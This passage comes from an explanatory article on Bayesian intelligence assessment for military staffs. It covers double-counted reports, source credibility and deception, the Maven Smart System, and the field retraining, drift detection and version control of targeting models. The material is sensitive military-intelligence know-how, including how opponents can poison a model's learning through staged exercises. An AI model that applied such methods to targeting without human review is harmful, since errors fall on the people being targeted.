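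|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Attack preparation | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Routine rotation | 0.25 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |

Counting a copy of the border report as new evidence raises the probability of attack preparation from 29% to 72%, although nobody has looked at the border again. Another copy would raise it to 94%. The error also carries into later steps, so when the report of cancelled leave arrives, the staff gets 84% instead of 46%.

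*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), a paper on how trust passes through networks of people, defines double counting as combining two opinions when the evidence behind one depends on the evidence behind the other. In its example, two opinions pass through the same intermediary. Including him twice in the calculation makes the result look more certain than including him once, though the evidence is the same. The remedy is to rewrite the calculation so that the shared part appears only once.

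In a Bayesian network, the staff can do this by adding a node for the original report. An arrow runs from the hypothesis to this node, and further arrows run from the node to the two channels. The likelihoods of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.02 now belong to the original report. Whether the ally passes it on depends on the ally's liaison office and not on what the army across the border intends, so:

P(relay | original report, H) = P(relay | original report)

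The relay is equally probable under every hypothesis, so the probability of attack preparation stays at 29%. If channels sometimes garble messages, a second copy adds a little evidence because it makes it less likely that the message was garbled. But no number of copies can raise the probability above the 29% that the original supports.

Suppose instead that the second report comes from a drone crew that saw the hospital for itself. It would still be wrong to treat the reports as independent evidence of an attack and raise the probability to 72%. The 0.60 mostly reflects how often an army that plans to attack brings its hospitals forward, and seeing the same hospital twice doesn't make its presence stronger evidence of an attack. The network therefore also needs a node for the hospital itself. If each observer reports a hospital 90% of the time when there is one and 1% of the time when there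 isn't, the drone crew's report raises the probability of attack preparation only from 29% to 31%, because the staff already had little doubt that the hospital existed.

Many sources are only partly independent. Two analysts, for example, may look at different images but use the same out-of-date recognition guide. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard result for such cases when errors are normally distributed: k reports whose errors have correlation ρ carry as much information as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent reports. With a correlation of 0.5, three reports are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and adding more reports never raises the total above two.

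When the correlation between reports is unknown, engineers can use cautious methods. Covariance intersection merges position estimates without overstating their precision, whatever the correlation is. The cautious rule is a similar option for the Dempster-Shafer method. With either, combining a report with itself changes nothing. But both methods discard real evidence when the sources are independent.

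A staff usually gains more from finding out where a report came from than from better mathematics. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) recommends tracking the independence of reports for this reason, and warns of an "echo chamber" in which one piece of information keeps coming back. The main obstacle, it notes, is that the data attached to a report rarely show what other information influenced its conclusions. The border staff could telephone the liaison office, but it would be quicker if every report carried a code for its original source. The code need not reveal who the source is.

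A source can also depend on another by contradicting it. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), a paper on conflicting data on the web, distinguishes sources that copy others from sources that choose to contradict them. A ministry that denies whatever an opposition newspaper prints would deny a true story too, so its denial is hardly evidence against the story.

### Language models and repeated evidence

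Language models now do some of this combining, and people commonly tell them to count each source once as a precaution. Shao and colleagues tested whether this precaution works. Each case had a hidden yes-or-no fact and three reports from each of two sources. A single report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how far the reports from one source shared their errors, from not at all to exact copies. They put these figures in the prompt so that they could compare the model's answer with an exact one.

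When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases and so discarded four of the six reports. This raised their typical error from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 cases and came slightly closer to the right answer than without it. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were copies.

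The rule "count each source once" is right for the ally's relay but wrong for a drone crew that reports three different things on three flights. The cases were artificial, and the prompts included figures for dependence that no staff would have. Still, the result is a reason not to write such a rule into a prompt and then check only whether the model obeys it.

A model may also recognise that two reports share an origin but fail to allow for this when combining them. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with medical evidence, asking models in separate calls to identify reports of the same clinical trial and to combine the evidence. Recognising the connection did not ensure that the models used it, according to a summary of this work by Shao and colleagues. A staff officer can't assume that a model's summary accounts for a shared source just because the model correctly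 identified it when asked.

### Reliability and deception

NATO staffs commonly grade reports with the Admiralty Code, which combines a letter for the reliability of the source, from A to F, with a number for the credibility of the information, from 1 to 6, so A1 is the best grade. The code is quick to use, but it gives no likelihoods, so somebody still has to decide how much a B2 report should change the assessment. Information gets a better credibility grade when other sources confirm it. If a confirming source is only repeating the original report, the grade counts the same evidence twice, even before anyone calculates a combined assessment.

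A probability model needs two figures for each source: how often it reports a claim when the claim is true, and how often when the claim is false. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes the two extremes, and most sources fall somewhere between them. A truth-teller's figures are 100% and 0%. A randomiser has the same figure for both, so its reports are not evidence.

Suppose the hospital report came from an informant instead of an image. The staff thinks there is a 60% chance that he is honest and his report is as good as the image, and a 40% chance that he is making things up. If he is making things up, the staff thinks there is a 20% chance he would claim to have seen hospitals, whatever the army was doing. The likelihood of his report is then 0.14 for an exercise, 0.44 for attack preparation and 0.09 for a rotation. The probability of attack preparation rises from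 5% to 15%, about half the probability the image would have justified.

The same calculation lowers the chance that he is honest from 60% to 44%. Forward hospitals are unusual, and someone inventing reports would mention them more often than an honest observer would see them. *Credibility Models* (Twardy, Wright and colleagues, 2007) builds this into a network for intelligence work. The network treats a source's objectivity, competence and truthfulness as hypotheses, so each report is evidence about them as well as about the world. In the paper's example, a source gives assurances that a village is safe. If somebody discredits him, the network's assessment may change to hostile. *Credibility Models for Multi-Source Fusion*, by Wright and Laskey, also includes the circumstances in which the source collected the information, since a good observer may have had a bad view.

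The informant lost credibility because his report surprised a staff that thought attacks were rare. If the staff was wrong about that, it has marked down a good source for being right. The staff should therefore also check his earlier reports against what later proved true.

Deception differs from ordinary unreliability because the deceiver chooses what the staff will see. Suppose that when an army holds an exercise without forward hospitals, its leaders put up empty hospital tents one time in five to look more threatening. The probability of seeing the hospital image during an exercise then rises from 0.10 to 0.28, and the probability of attack preparation after the image is 13% instead of 29%. A second camera doesn't help, since it photographs the same tents. The staff needs evidence that would distinguish a real hospital from an empty one, such as whether surgeons and blood supplies have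 arrived.

Leaders who plan to attack may hide their hospitals until the night before, so the absence of hospitals is less reassuring than it looks. But a staff that suspects deception everywhere may judge the same image about equally likely under every hypothesis, and then it can learn almost nothing from images.

### The age of the information

The calculation depends on the date when something was observed, not the later date when the staff received the report. Suppose the hospital image is eight days old when it arrives, and the staff's priors are for the day it was taken. The 29% is then the probability for that day. Applying the previous section's daily rates for leaders changing their minds gives about 20% for today, but a staff that treats the image as new will use 29%.

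Tracking software similarly projects a unit's last known state forward to the time of the next report before deciding whether the two match. The time between reports therefore affects whether they are matched to the same unit. For example, a 12-kilometre gap between two reported positions of a tank battalion would be odd after an hour but normal after a day.

Information goes out of date at very different speeds. A tank's reported position may be useless by the evening, while a barracks usually stays a barracks for decades, so people are tempted to stop checking it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a preliminary assessment of a US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, according to which US intelligence maps did not show that the former military building had become a school. Each item in the database needs the date it was last confirmed, and the model should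 lower its confidence in the item as time passes without a new confirmation.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System is the best documented system in use. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became its main industry partner after Google withdrew in 2018. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents, and interviews in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

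US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The feeds include radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whom Klare cites. The number of data sources is a poor measure of how independent they are, since several feeds may process the same satellite image.

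Vision models search the imagery and mark what they find with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts then review the labels. CSIS says that Maven makes this quick and straightforward and can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it does not measure rigour. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling, which is some evidence that users did not simply accept the labels. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes Maven as a platform into which the military plugs external models. The vision models may therefore come from outside suppliers, whose errors can enter the common picture as labels on a map.

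Language models came later. Anthropic's Claude did this work from late 2024 until a contract dispute led the Pentagon to seek replacements. According to CSIS, Palantir's documents list separate tools for analysing documents that users upload, providing interactive assistants, and building functions that run on a language model. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Double counting could do harm here, because a model might treat twenty detections of one truck as twenty trucks. How Maven's language models handle this is not public.

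Officials often describe Maven as fusing data. Stanley spoke of replacing eight or nine systems with "a single visualization tool", and the Pentagon's AI chief puts the number at "six, eight, ten" in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), a think-tank expert calls Maven "essentially an overlay". Putting all the reports on one map is valuable because analysts used to spend 97% of their time just getting the data together, according to Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director. Turning that map into an assessment still requires a person or a program to decide whether two icons represent the same battalion and what that battalion is there to do.

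| Part of Maven | Main public source | Does it give probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | A journalist's book and Pentagon officials | Not public, and neither is any weighting of sources by reliability |
| Image detections | Pentagon demonstrations | Detectors of this kind normally compute a score for each label, but whether Maven's users see it, or can read it as a probability, is not public |
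| Human validation | Think-tank studies | People check labels, and no account describes them giving probabilities |
| Language-model tools | Palantir documents and a former official | They produce text, with no published calculation behind it |
| Assessment of what a force intends | Hardly described | No published probabilities for rival explanations |

CSIS's account, the most detailed of these, mentions no probabilities. Much of Maven is secret, so it may contain them, but outsiders can't tell whether its users see anything like the border staff's table of hypotheses.

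Nearly all the published results are about speed and staff numbers. Probasco reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of over 2,000. Probasco relied on interviews with people involved in the programme and on attending one exercise in June 2023. The comparison is between an exercise and a war two decades earlier, and much besides Maven had changed. It is good evidence that far fewer people can now handle the workflow, but not that their picture of the enemy was at least as accurate. Less evidence is available from the war with Iran, since the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Pigman on how Maven had performed.

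Maven's spread is easier to establish. A May 2024 contract was to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the military's top-level operational headquarters (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. According to a Pentagon official's figures, reported by Harper, Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026, less than half the September number, which points to similar growth. The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

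### Delta and the allied versions

Ukraine's Delta, a shared digital map, serves some of the same purposes, but there is even less evidence on how it combines reports. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, finds targets and puts them on a map. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes this figure. It is a government claim about AI in general and does not mention Delta. The figure measures how much video the software processes. For an assessment, it would be more useful to know how often several streams show the same vehicle and what happens when they do.

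Chatham House reports that NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland has now signed a contract for the system too. Allies that use Maven can share information faster, but their assessments may become less independent. If an American and a Polish headquarters both report a missile battery, both reports may come from a single detection by one vision model.

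Secrecy makes repeated reports harder to notice. Maven can restrict what users see according to their role and clearance, which helped NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. An allied analyst who is allowed to read a report but not see its source can't check whether it repeats one she already has. The code suggested for identifying sources in the border staff's liaison reports would also help, if it stays attached when one country releases a report to another.

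## Revising the model during operations

The border staff's model gives a 10% chance that an exercise includes forward field hospitals, because one of the ten well-documented exercises had them. If the army they are watching has since started taking field hospitals on most exercises, the staff will keep mistaking ordinary exercises for possible attacks until somebody revises the model.

The simplest revision changes a number in a probability table. A deeper one changes the model's structure, meaning its variables and the arrows between them. Staffs can also replace a whole component, such as the image classifier, or a data feed. This kind of revision may be the hardest to notice, because the meaning of the reports entering the network can change while every table stays the same.

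### Changing the numbers

The usual way to learn a probability from cases is to keep counts. The staff writes its 10% likelihood of forward hospitals given an exercise as 1 exercise with hospitals and 9 without. Over the next two years the army holds five more exercises, four of them with hospitals. The counts are now 5 and 10, so the likelihood rises to 5/15, or 33%. If the staff changes nothing else, the hospital image that used to raise the probability of attack preparation from 5% to 29% now raises it to only 11%.

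The two counts define a Beta distribution, a curve over all the values that the true rate might have. The curve narrows as the counts grow. A variable with more than two outcomes has one count for each, and the curve is then called a Dirichlet distribution. If the counts add up to s and the estimate is m, the variance is:

m × (1 − m) / (s + 1)

For the staff's 0.33, this gives a standard deviation of 0.12. Raising or lowering the likelihood by that much gives an attack probability between 9% and 16%, a useful range to show a commander next to the 11%.

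Olesen, Lauritzen and Jensen (2013), in *aHUGIN*, describe a program that adjusts the tables of a Bayesian network in this way after every case. The user first has to say how many cases the starting figure should count as, known as its equivalent sample size. The default for a yes-or-no variable is 10, the weight the border staff used. An expert without any cases can give a range instead. The program converts "about 35%, and probably between 30% and 40%" into counts of 31.5 and 58.5, which gives the expert's opinion the weight of 90 observed cases.

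Old exercises may be a poor guide to what the army does now, so the staff might halve the old counts before adding the new ones. Halving gives 0.5 and 4.5, and adding the five new exercises gives 4.5 and 5.5. The likelihood is then 0.45, and the probability of an attack is 8.6%. aHUGIN reduces the old counts gradually, multiplying them by a forgetting factor q, slightly below 1, each time a case arrives. The total then settles at no more than 1/(1 − q), which is the equivalent of 100 cases when q is 0.99. At that value, a case loses half its weight after 69 newer ones have arrived.

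| How the staff learns from the same five exercises | Likelihood of hospitals given an exercise | Attack preparation after the hospital image |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the old figure | 0.10 | 29% |
| It treats the old figure as worth 100 cases | 0.13 | 23% |
| It treats the old figure as worth 10 cases | 0.33 | 11% |
| It halves those 10 cases first | 0.45 | 8.6% |

Olesen and his co-authors tested the program on a small textbook network for chest diseases, with 10,000 simulated patients in each of 36 experiments. When the program could see every variable, it found the correct probabilities quickly, and the starting figures stopped mattering after a few hundred cases. They also simulated a falling share of smokers. When the program did not forget old cases, it adapted more and more slowly. With a memory of 1,000 cases it followed the decline almost correctly, and with a memory of 100 it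 fluctuated more around the right value.

A simulation can run a few hundred cases quickly, but the border staff gets only five exercises in two years. The starting weight and the forgetting factor, which are both set by judgement, will therefore strongly influence the answer for as long as anyone on the staff is likely to serve there.

Learning also goes wrong when the program has no data on something it is learning about. In some of the experiments it could observe smoking and breathlessness but not bronchitis, which links them. It overestimated how common bronchitis was among smokers and underestimated how often bronchitis caused breathlessness. The two errors cancelled out, so its predictions about smoking and breathlessness were still correct. With a memory of 100 cases, it ended up estimating that all patients with bronchitis were breathless. A border model could go wrong in the same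 way if the staff sees hospitals and troop movements but seldom finds out what the army's leaders intended.

Olesen and colleagues reject adding partial counts for such cases because it creates false precision. Suppose the staff knows that a build-up was an exercise but has no information about hospitals. If it adds 0.1 to one count and 0.9 to the other, the estimate stays at 10% but now appears to rest on 11 cases instead of 10. Olesen and colleagues' own method is also approximate, but it takes account of how much information each case provides.

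Yuan, Zheng and Shi (2015), in *Situation Assessment Algorithm for Online Parameters Learning in Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, apply similar counting to battlefield assessment. Experts fix the structure, and the algorithm learns the probabilities as observations arrive, starting from a Dirichlet distribution because battlefield samples are small. In simulation the algorithm was fast and accurate. This shows that it can learn probabilities programmed into a simulation, but a real force may not have stable probabilities to learn.

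### Changing the structure

Suppose the army has issued new medical regulations, and hospitals now go on most exercises. The counting method averages the old habit with the new one, so its estimate of 0.33 matches neither. Olesen and his co-authors mention the alternative of adding a node for the context. The border staff could define two habits in advance, an old one in which 10% of exercises have forward hospitals and a new one in which 80% do. They could then give the new habit a 5% chance of being in force. Seeing hospitals at four out of five exercises would raise that chance to 98%, and the probability of attack preparation after the image would fall to 5%.

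This version reacts much faster than counting because someone thought of the new habit beforehand. If the real change is something else, such as hospitals moving forward only in winter, neither habit fits, and the model will converge on whichever fits better.

Other designs let software change the network itself during operations. Das, Grey and Gonsalves (2002), in *Situation assessment via Bayesian belief networks*, assemble a network in real time from a library of smaller ones, much as Laskey and Mahoney do with their fragments. In later work on this approach, experts build the library offline, and a machine-learning program then tunes the probabilities, and if necessary the structure, while the model is in use. The demonstration used a scenario in which a headquarters monitors an air campaign. An advantage of this approach is that experts can inspect the library at leisure, but they will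 not have inspected the network after the program has tuned it.

Mirmoeini and Krishnamurthy (2005), in *Reconfigurable Bayesian networks for adaptive situation assessment in battlespace*, also reconfigure networks as the situation changes, and report that their algorithm worked in numerical examples from a battlefield scenario. Mirmoeini's thesis from the same year arranges the networks in a hierarchy and reconfigures them on two timescales. For the border staff, that could mean changing the networks for individual brigades every few hours and the network for the whole army every few weeks. Separate timescales make sense because a brigade's activity changes faster than an army's plans. But the numerical examples don't show how fast either one changes in a real campaign, and reconfiguring too often will fit the networks to noise.

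*Situation assessment using variable structure interval probability dynamic Bayesian network* (Hu, Liu and Shi, 2010) describes a model in which a rule changes the structure as the situation changes, and each probability is a range instead of a single value. In an air-combat simulation, the model identified the typical situations correctly even with occasional observation errors. Untypical situations and errors that an enemy causes on purpose matter more to a staff. *Combat State Assessment Based on Improved Structure-Variable Dynamic Bayesian Network* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2018) reports that variable-structure networks cope with sudden change but still have trouble in the transition from one stage of combat to the next. That is a serious weakness for warning, since the border staff most needs to catch the transition from exercise to attack.

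*Adaptive Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, goes further and lets both the probabilities and the links between variables change at every time step. It reports only preliminary results. A model that can change more needs more data to distinguish real changes from random variation, and it is harder for a reviewer to determine what the model looked like on a given day.

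In all these tests, researchers created both the algorithm and the environment it had to learn. No opponent was trying to mislead the model, and the researchers had the right answers to score it against. *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) likewise found promising laboratory work and called for tests in real situations.

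### Replacing a component or a data feed

Suppose the border staff gets a new image classifier. It recognises 90% of field hospitals but also labels one ordinary camp in ten as a hospital. The staff's table assumes that a report of a hospital means there is one. With the new classifier, the likelihood of a hospital report is 0.18 for an exercise, 0.58 for attack preparation and about 0.12 for a rotation, so the probability of attack preparation should be 16%, but the unrevised table still gives 29%. A reviewer who compares the network's tables with last month's won't find this error, because the tables haven't changed.

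Replacing the language model can have similar effects, and there is even less in writing to compare. The models that Shao and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they followed the same instruction, so a prompt that a staff has refined on one model may lead its successor to treat the same reports differently.

The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic is a recent, large-scale example of such a replacement. In February the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September officials were preparing a fast-tracked move of all classified AI work to other models by October. Because so many staffs use Maven, a new language model can change what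 thousands of people read at once.

Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's Claude, with no operational impact. Two weeks later Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and that the military was struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. The press reports they link to for that struggle date from March, so the work may have finished since, as Sankar said. But Palantir sells the platform, and "no operational impact" could mean only that the service kept running. To learn whether assessments changed, somebody would have to give both models the same reports and compare the results.

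### Retraining in the field

Project Maven's team retrained its software during the project's first deployment, in late 2017. The developers had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but conditions at the deployment site were different, for example with more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. A few days into the trial, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time. The team revised the algorithm six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80%, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The article doesn't mention a fixed set of test video for measuring accuracy, so some of the gain could have come from easier footage in the second week.

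Maven's developers put a button marked "train AI" on the screen so that analysts could flag mistakes, such as a palm tree labelled as a person. When an analyst pressed it, the software saved the frames before and after the mistake. People relabelled those frames, and the developers retrained the algorithm and sent it back, sometimes in less than a day. Lt. Col. Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, described this process at a conference, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET. Some of the labellers were airmen waiting for their security clearances.

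The US Navy has built a similar process for the software that recognises mines in underwater drones' sensor data. Updating a model for new mines used to take up to six months. New tools cut that to a few days at a Navy exercise in autumn 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Navy has since awarded one of the suppliers, Domino Data Lab, a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Domino's software monitors how well models perform in the field, identifies failures and sends out corrections. A company executive said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. These figures measure how fast the Navy can change a model, but don't show whether the new version performs better.

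Ukraine retrains its models on the largest publicly known scale. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* describes a combat dataset that grows by thousands of videos a day and that a team of specialists continuously labels. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Avengers, the ministry's image-recognition platform, now has about 5 million images and video frames, many of them from Delta. According to 112.ua, the ministry keeps training the Avengers model on new data to improve recognition in difficult conditions. In 2025 the ministry said that Avengers could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in video streams. Measuring this rate for each version of the model on the same footage would show whether the retraining helps.

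Many Ukrainian companies choose small models, partly because they can retrain them quickly. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports this from interviews with officials and manufacturers and concludes that recognition models need continuous updates because the enemy keeps getting better at hiding.

### An opponent who supplies the data

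An opponent who knows that the border staff learns from exercises can try to manipulate what it learns. Two exercises with forward hospitals would change the staff's counts of exercises with and without them from 1 and 9 to 3 and 9, and the same image would then imply a 14% probability of attack preparation instead of 29%. If the staff had treated its starting figure as worth 100 cases, the opponent would need 20 such exercises to get the same effect. A strong forgetting factor makes this deception easier, because a few recent exercises soon outweigh a long record. The method predates computers. Egypt exercised repeatedly along the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973 under cover of another exercise.

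The learned likelihood is correct, because the exercises did include hospitals. Whether the army has changed its regulations or is staging a deception, a hospital near the border is now weaker evidence of an attack than it was. A staff that insisted on 0.10 would raise the alarm at nearly every exercise, and its commander would soon stop listening. It makes sense to find another indicator that is harder to stage, such as the movement of blood supplies.

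The staff can still get the prior for an attack wrong by adding the new exercises to its file of 40 past build-ups, which lowers the prior. Adding five exercises only reduces the final figure from 11% to 10%. But if the opponent staged 40 exercises to lower the staff's estimate, adding them would halve the prior to 2.5%.

The staff also learns more about exercises than about attacks, because it sees many exercises and almost no attacks. The five exercises changed the likelihood of hospitals under "exercise" but left the likelihood under "attack preparation" at 0.60. But an army that now takes hospitals everywhere would presumably take them to war more often too. If the staff raises the 0.60 to 0.90, the probability of attack preparation goes from 11% back up to 16%. Someone has to think of this correction, because no data will prompt it in time.

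The same contest moves faster with images. This year Russian forces began painting vivid stripes on military vehicles in Ukraine, apparently to confuse the software in Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of vehicles with this paint, after which the Russians could change the pattern. A photograph of a truck with a swirling design suggests that they may already have done so. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has published detection rates for painted and unpainted vehicles, but here too retraining is the right response, since a model that keeps missing striped trucks is wrong.

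### A model that learns from itself

Staff often use an assessment to decide where to look next. If the model then learns from what they find there, its earlier conclusions influence its later ones.

Suppose again that one exercise in five is very large, with forward hospitals on 42% of large exercises and 2% of small ones. The model ranks large build-ups as more worrying, so the staff sends its drones to watch those. Most of the exercises it records are then large, and the model's learned likelihood of seeing a hospital at an exercise rises towards 42%. Then a small build-up appears with a field hospital. Small exercises almost never have hospitals, so if the other figures are the same for small build-ups, the correct probability of attack preparation is 61%, but the model gives 9%.

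More data from the same flights would only increase the model's confidence in the 9%. The staff can break the loop by sending some flights to places it picks without the model, perhaps at random. It should also record the reason for each flight and keep the records of flights that found nothing, so that an analyst can later correct for the selection. *Adaptive battlespace situation assessment using a hierarchy of reconfigurable Bayesian networks* (Mirmoeini, 2005) includes feedback in the model itself, treating the battlespace as a system in which decisions depend on the networks' hypotheses. This is better than ignoring the feedback, but the staff would still have to know how its decisions affect what it sees.

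A shorter loop arises when the model's accepted conclusions become its training labels. Suppose three build-ups with forward hospitals end without anyone learning what the army intended. Each time, the model rates an exercise as the most probable hypothesis, an analyst accepts it, and the case is recorded as an exercise with hospitals. The counts become 4 and 9, and after the next hospital image the model gives attack preparation a probability of only 12%. The staff becomes much calmer, although it has learned nothing new about the army's intentions. By the original model's figures, there was a 64% chance that at least one of the three build-ups was an attack preparation that the leaders called off.

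The analyst's approval helps only if it rests on evidence the model did not have. Unresolved cases should stay out of the counts or go in as uncertain, using a method that does not treat uncertainty as data.

Corrections by users are better, because a person has looked at the image, but they are biased too. An analyst using Maven's button could easily catch a palm tree with a box around it, but a vehicle without a box is much easier to overlook. Retraining on such corrections alone would teach the software to raise fewer false alarms but might not reduce its misses. Labellers who search whole videos, including the parts where the software found nothing, can correct both kinds of error.

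### Noticing that the model no longer fits

Drift is a change in the world, or in the data, that makes a model's probabilities out of date. One warning sign is a set of reports that do not fit together. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, defined a measure of such conflict and used it in a medical diagnosis system called MUNIN. For two reports, it amounts to:

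conflict = log [ P(report 1) × P(report 2) / P(both reports) ]

The result is positive if the model gives the reports a lower probability of occurring together than they would have if they were unrelated. Suppose the border staff has the hospital image and then hears that trains are taking the old brigades home, which it expects in 90% of rotations, 5% of exercises and 2% of attack preparations. Given each report's overall probability, the two would occur together 2.7% of the time if they were unrelated. The model gives 0.9%, so the reports conflict.

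When reports seem to conflict, one of them may be false, the model may be out of date, or the case may be a rare one, such as a rotation in which the arriving brigades have brought their own hospital. Jensen and his co-authors discuss how to tell conflicting data from a rare case, but a single case is seldom enough to show whether the model is out of date.

A run of cases is more informative. If hospitals went on 10% of exercises, the chance of seeing them in at least four of the next five would be about 1 in 2,200. That figure overstates how surprising the run would be, because the 10% is based on only ten exercises. Allowing for this with the Beta distribution raises the chance to about 1 in 200, which is still small enough to justify an investigation.

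Such a test does not show why the numbers changed. The army may have new regulations, or an opponent may be staging exercises. Or the imagery unit may have started calling first-aid tents "field hospitals", in which case the army hasn't changed and the remedy is to correct the labels. A system that automatically relearns the likelihood after every alarm treats all these cases alike.

Drift in the attack row of the table is almost impossible to detect because the two past attacks on file are too few to test. The staff can watch for changes in the opponent's doctrine and equipment, and in how other armies have recently started wars, but assessing these changes requires judgement, and the lack of an alert from the drift monitor is not evidence that they haven't occurred.

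### Controlling the changes

Published accounts of Maven's early retraining, the Navy's mine software and Avengers give plenty of detail about speed but very little about who approves a new version. The closest public example of a control is in Ukraine, where outside developers submit their training and validation code to a secure platform and cannot copy the data. The platform has a yearly audit, according to UNITED24 Media. These measures protect the data from theft, but they do not protect the staff from a bad model.

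To control revisions, a staff can start by numbering every version of the model and printing the number on each assessment. A commander who sees 29% from version 1 and 11% from version 2 at least knows to ask what changed. The version has to cover everything that can affect the result: the tables, the arrows, the classifier, the language model and its prompts, the data feeds, and the cases from which the model learned.

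A named person, preferably someone who did not build the model, should approve each version. The approver needs to see both the edited parameter and its effect on assessments. Changing one likelihood from 0.10 to 0.33 looks like a technical adjustment, but if it lowers the probability of an attack from 29% to 11%, which may be below an alert threshold, it plainly needs a reason.

Before approving the new version, the staff can run it alongside the old one on the same incoming reports and have analysts examine every case where the two versions differ noticeably. This catches mistakes such as a classifier labeling ordinary camps as hospitals. The comparison is much less effective for rare events, because two versions can agree through a year of exercises and still differ greatly on the one build-up that precedes an attack. To help with this, the staff can replay past and invented attacks as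 part of the retesting that every revision requires.

Limits on automatic change are useful if they cap the total change in assessments since a person last approved the model. Suppose the software may adjust likelihoods by itself as long as no assessment in a fixed set of reference cases moves by more than five points. With a starting figure worth ten cases, the first new exercise with hospitals would take the 29% to 18%, so the software would have to stop for approval. With a starting figure worth 100 cases, each such exercise moves it by less than two points, and the software could continue indefinitely if the limit applied to each update separately. The staff should therefore measure the five points from the last version that a person approved, so that four such exercises in a row would trigger a review.

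Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, works only if the staff has kept the earlier version complete and can still run it. If a component was replaced because its supplier is no longer allowed on the network, as with Claude, the staff cannot go back to it. Rollback also does not undo the effects of the bad version, so the staff has to rerun the assessments made while that version was in use, remove any labels it produced, and tell the people who read its output.

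In an emergency, approval may take too long. A reasonable rule is that the duty officer can switch off a component or return to an approved version immediately, while anything new must wait for the approver. Staff under pressure will probably resent the wait when a new version looks like an obvious improvement, but that is also when they are least inclined to check it.

### How often the model should change

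| Policy | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen: nobody changes the model during the operation | Everyone uses the version that passed its tests, and an assessment is easy to repeat | The world changes and the model becomes steadily less accurate |
| Periodically updated: people approve new versions at intervals or after a warning of drift | A person can check each change and ask who benefits from it | The model is out of date between updates, and the reviews take up scarce experts |
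| Continuously learning: every case changes the model | It adapts as soon as the data do | It learns from staged events and its own mistakes, and no tested version exists for long |

A frozen model is a poor choice for recognising equipment. Maven's first algorithms had to work over unfamiliar terrain when they were deployed, and Russian crews can repaint a truck in an afternoon. Classifiers also produce plenty of images that people can label within a day, so developers can retrain them often and test each version on footage held out of training. Even for this task, frequent updates do not require continuous learning. Maven's team produced six versions in about eight days, and each could have been tested or withdrawn separately.

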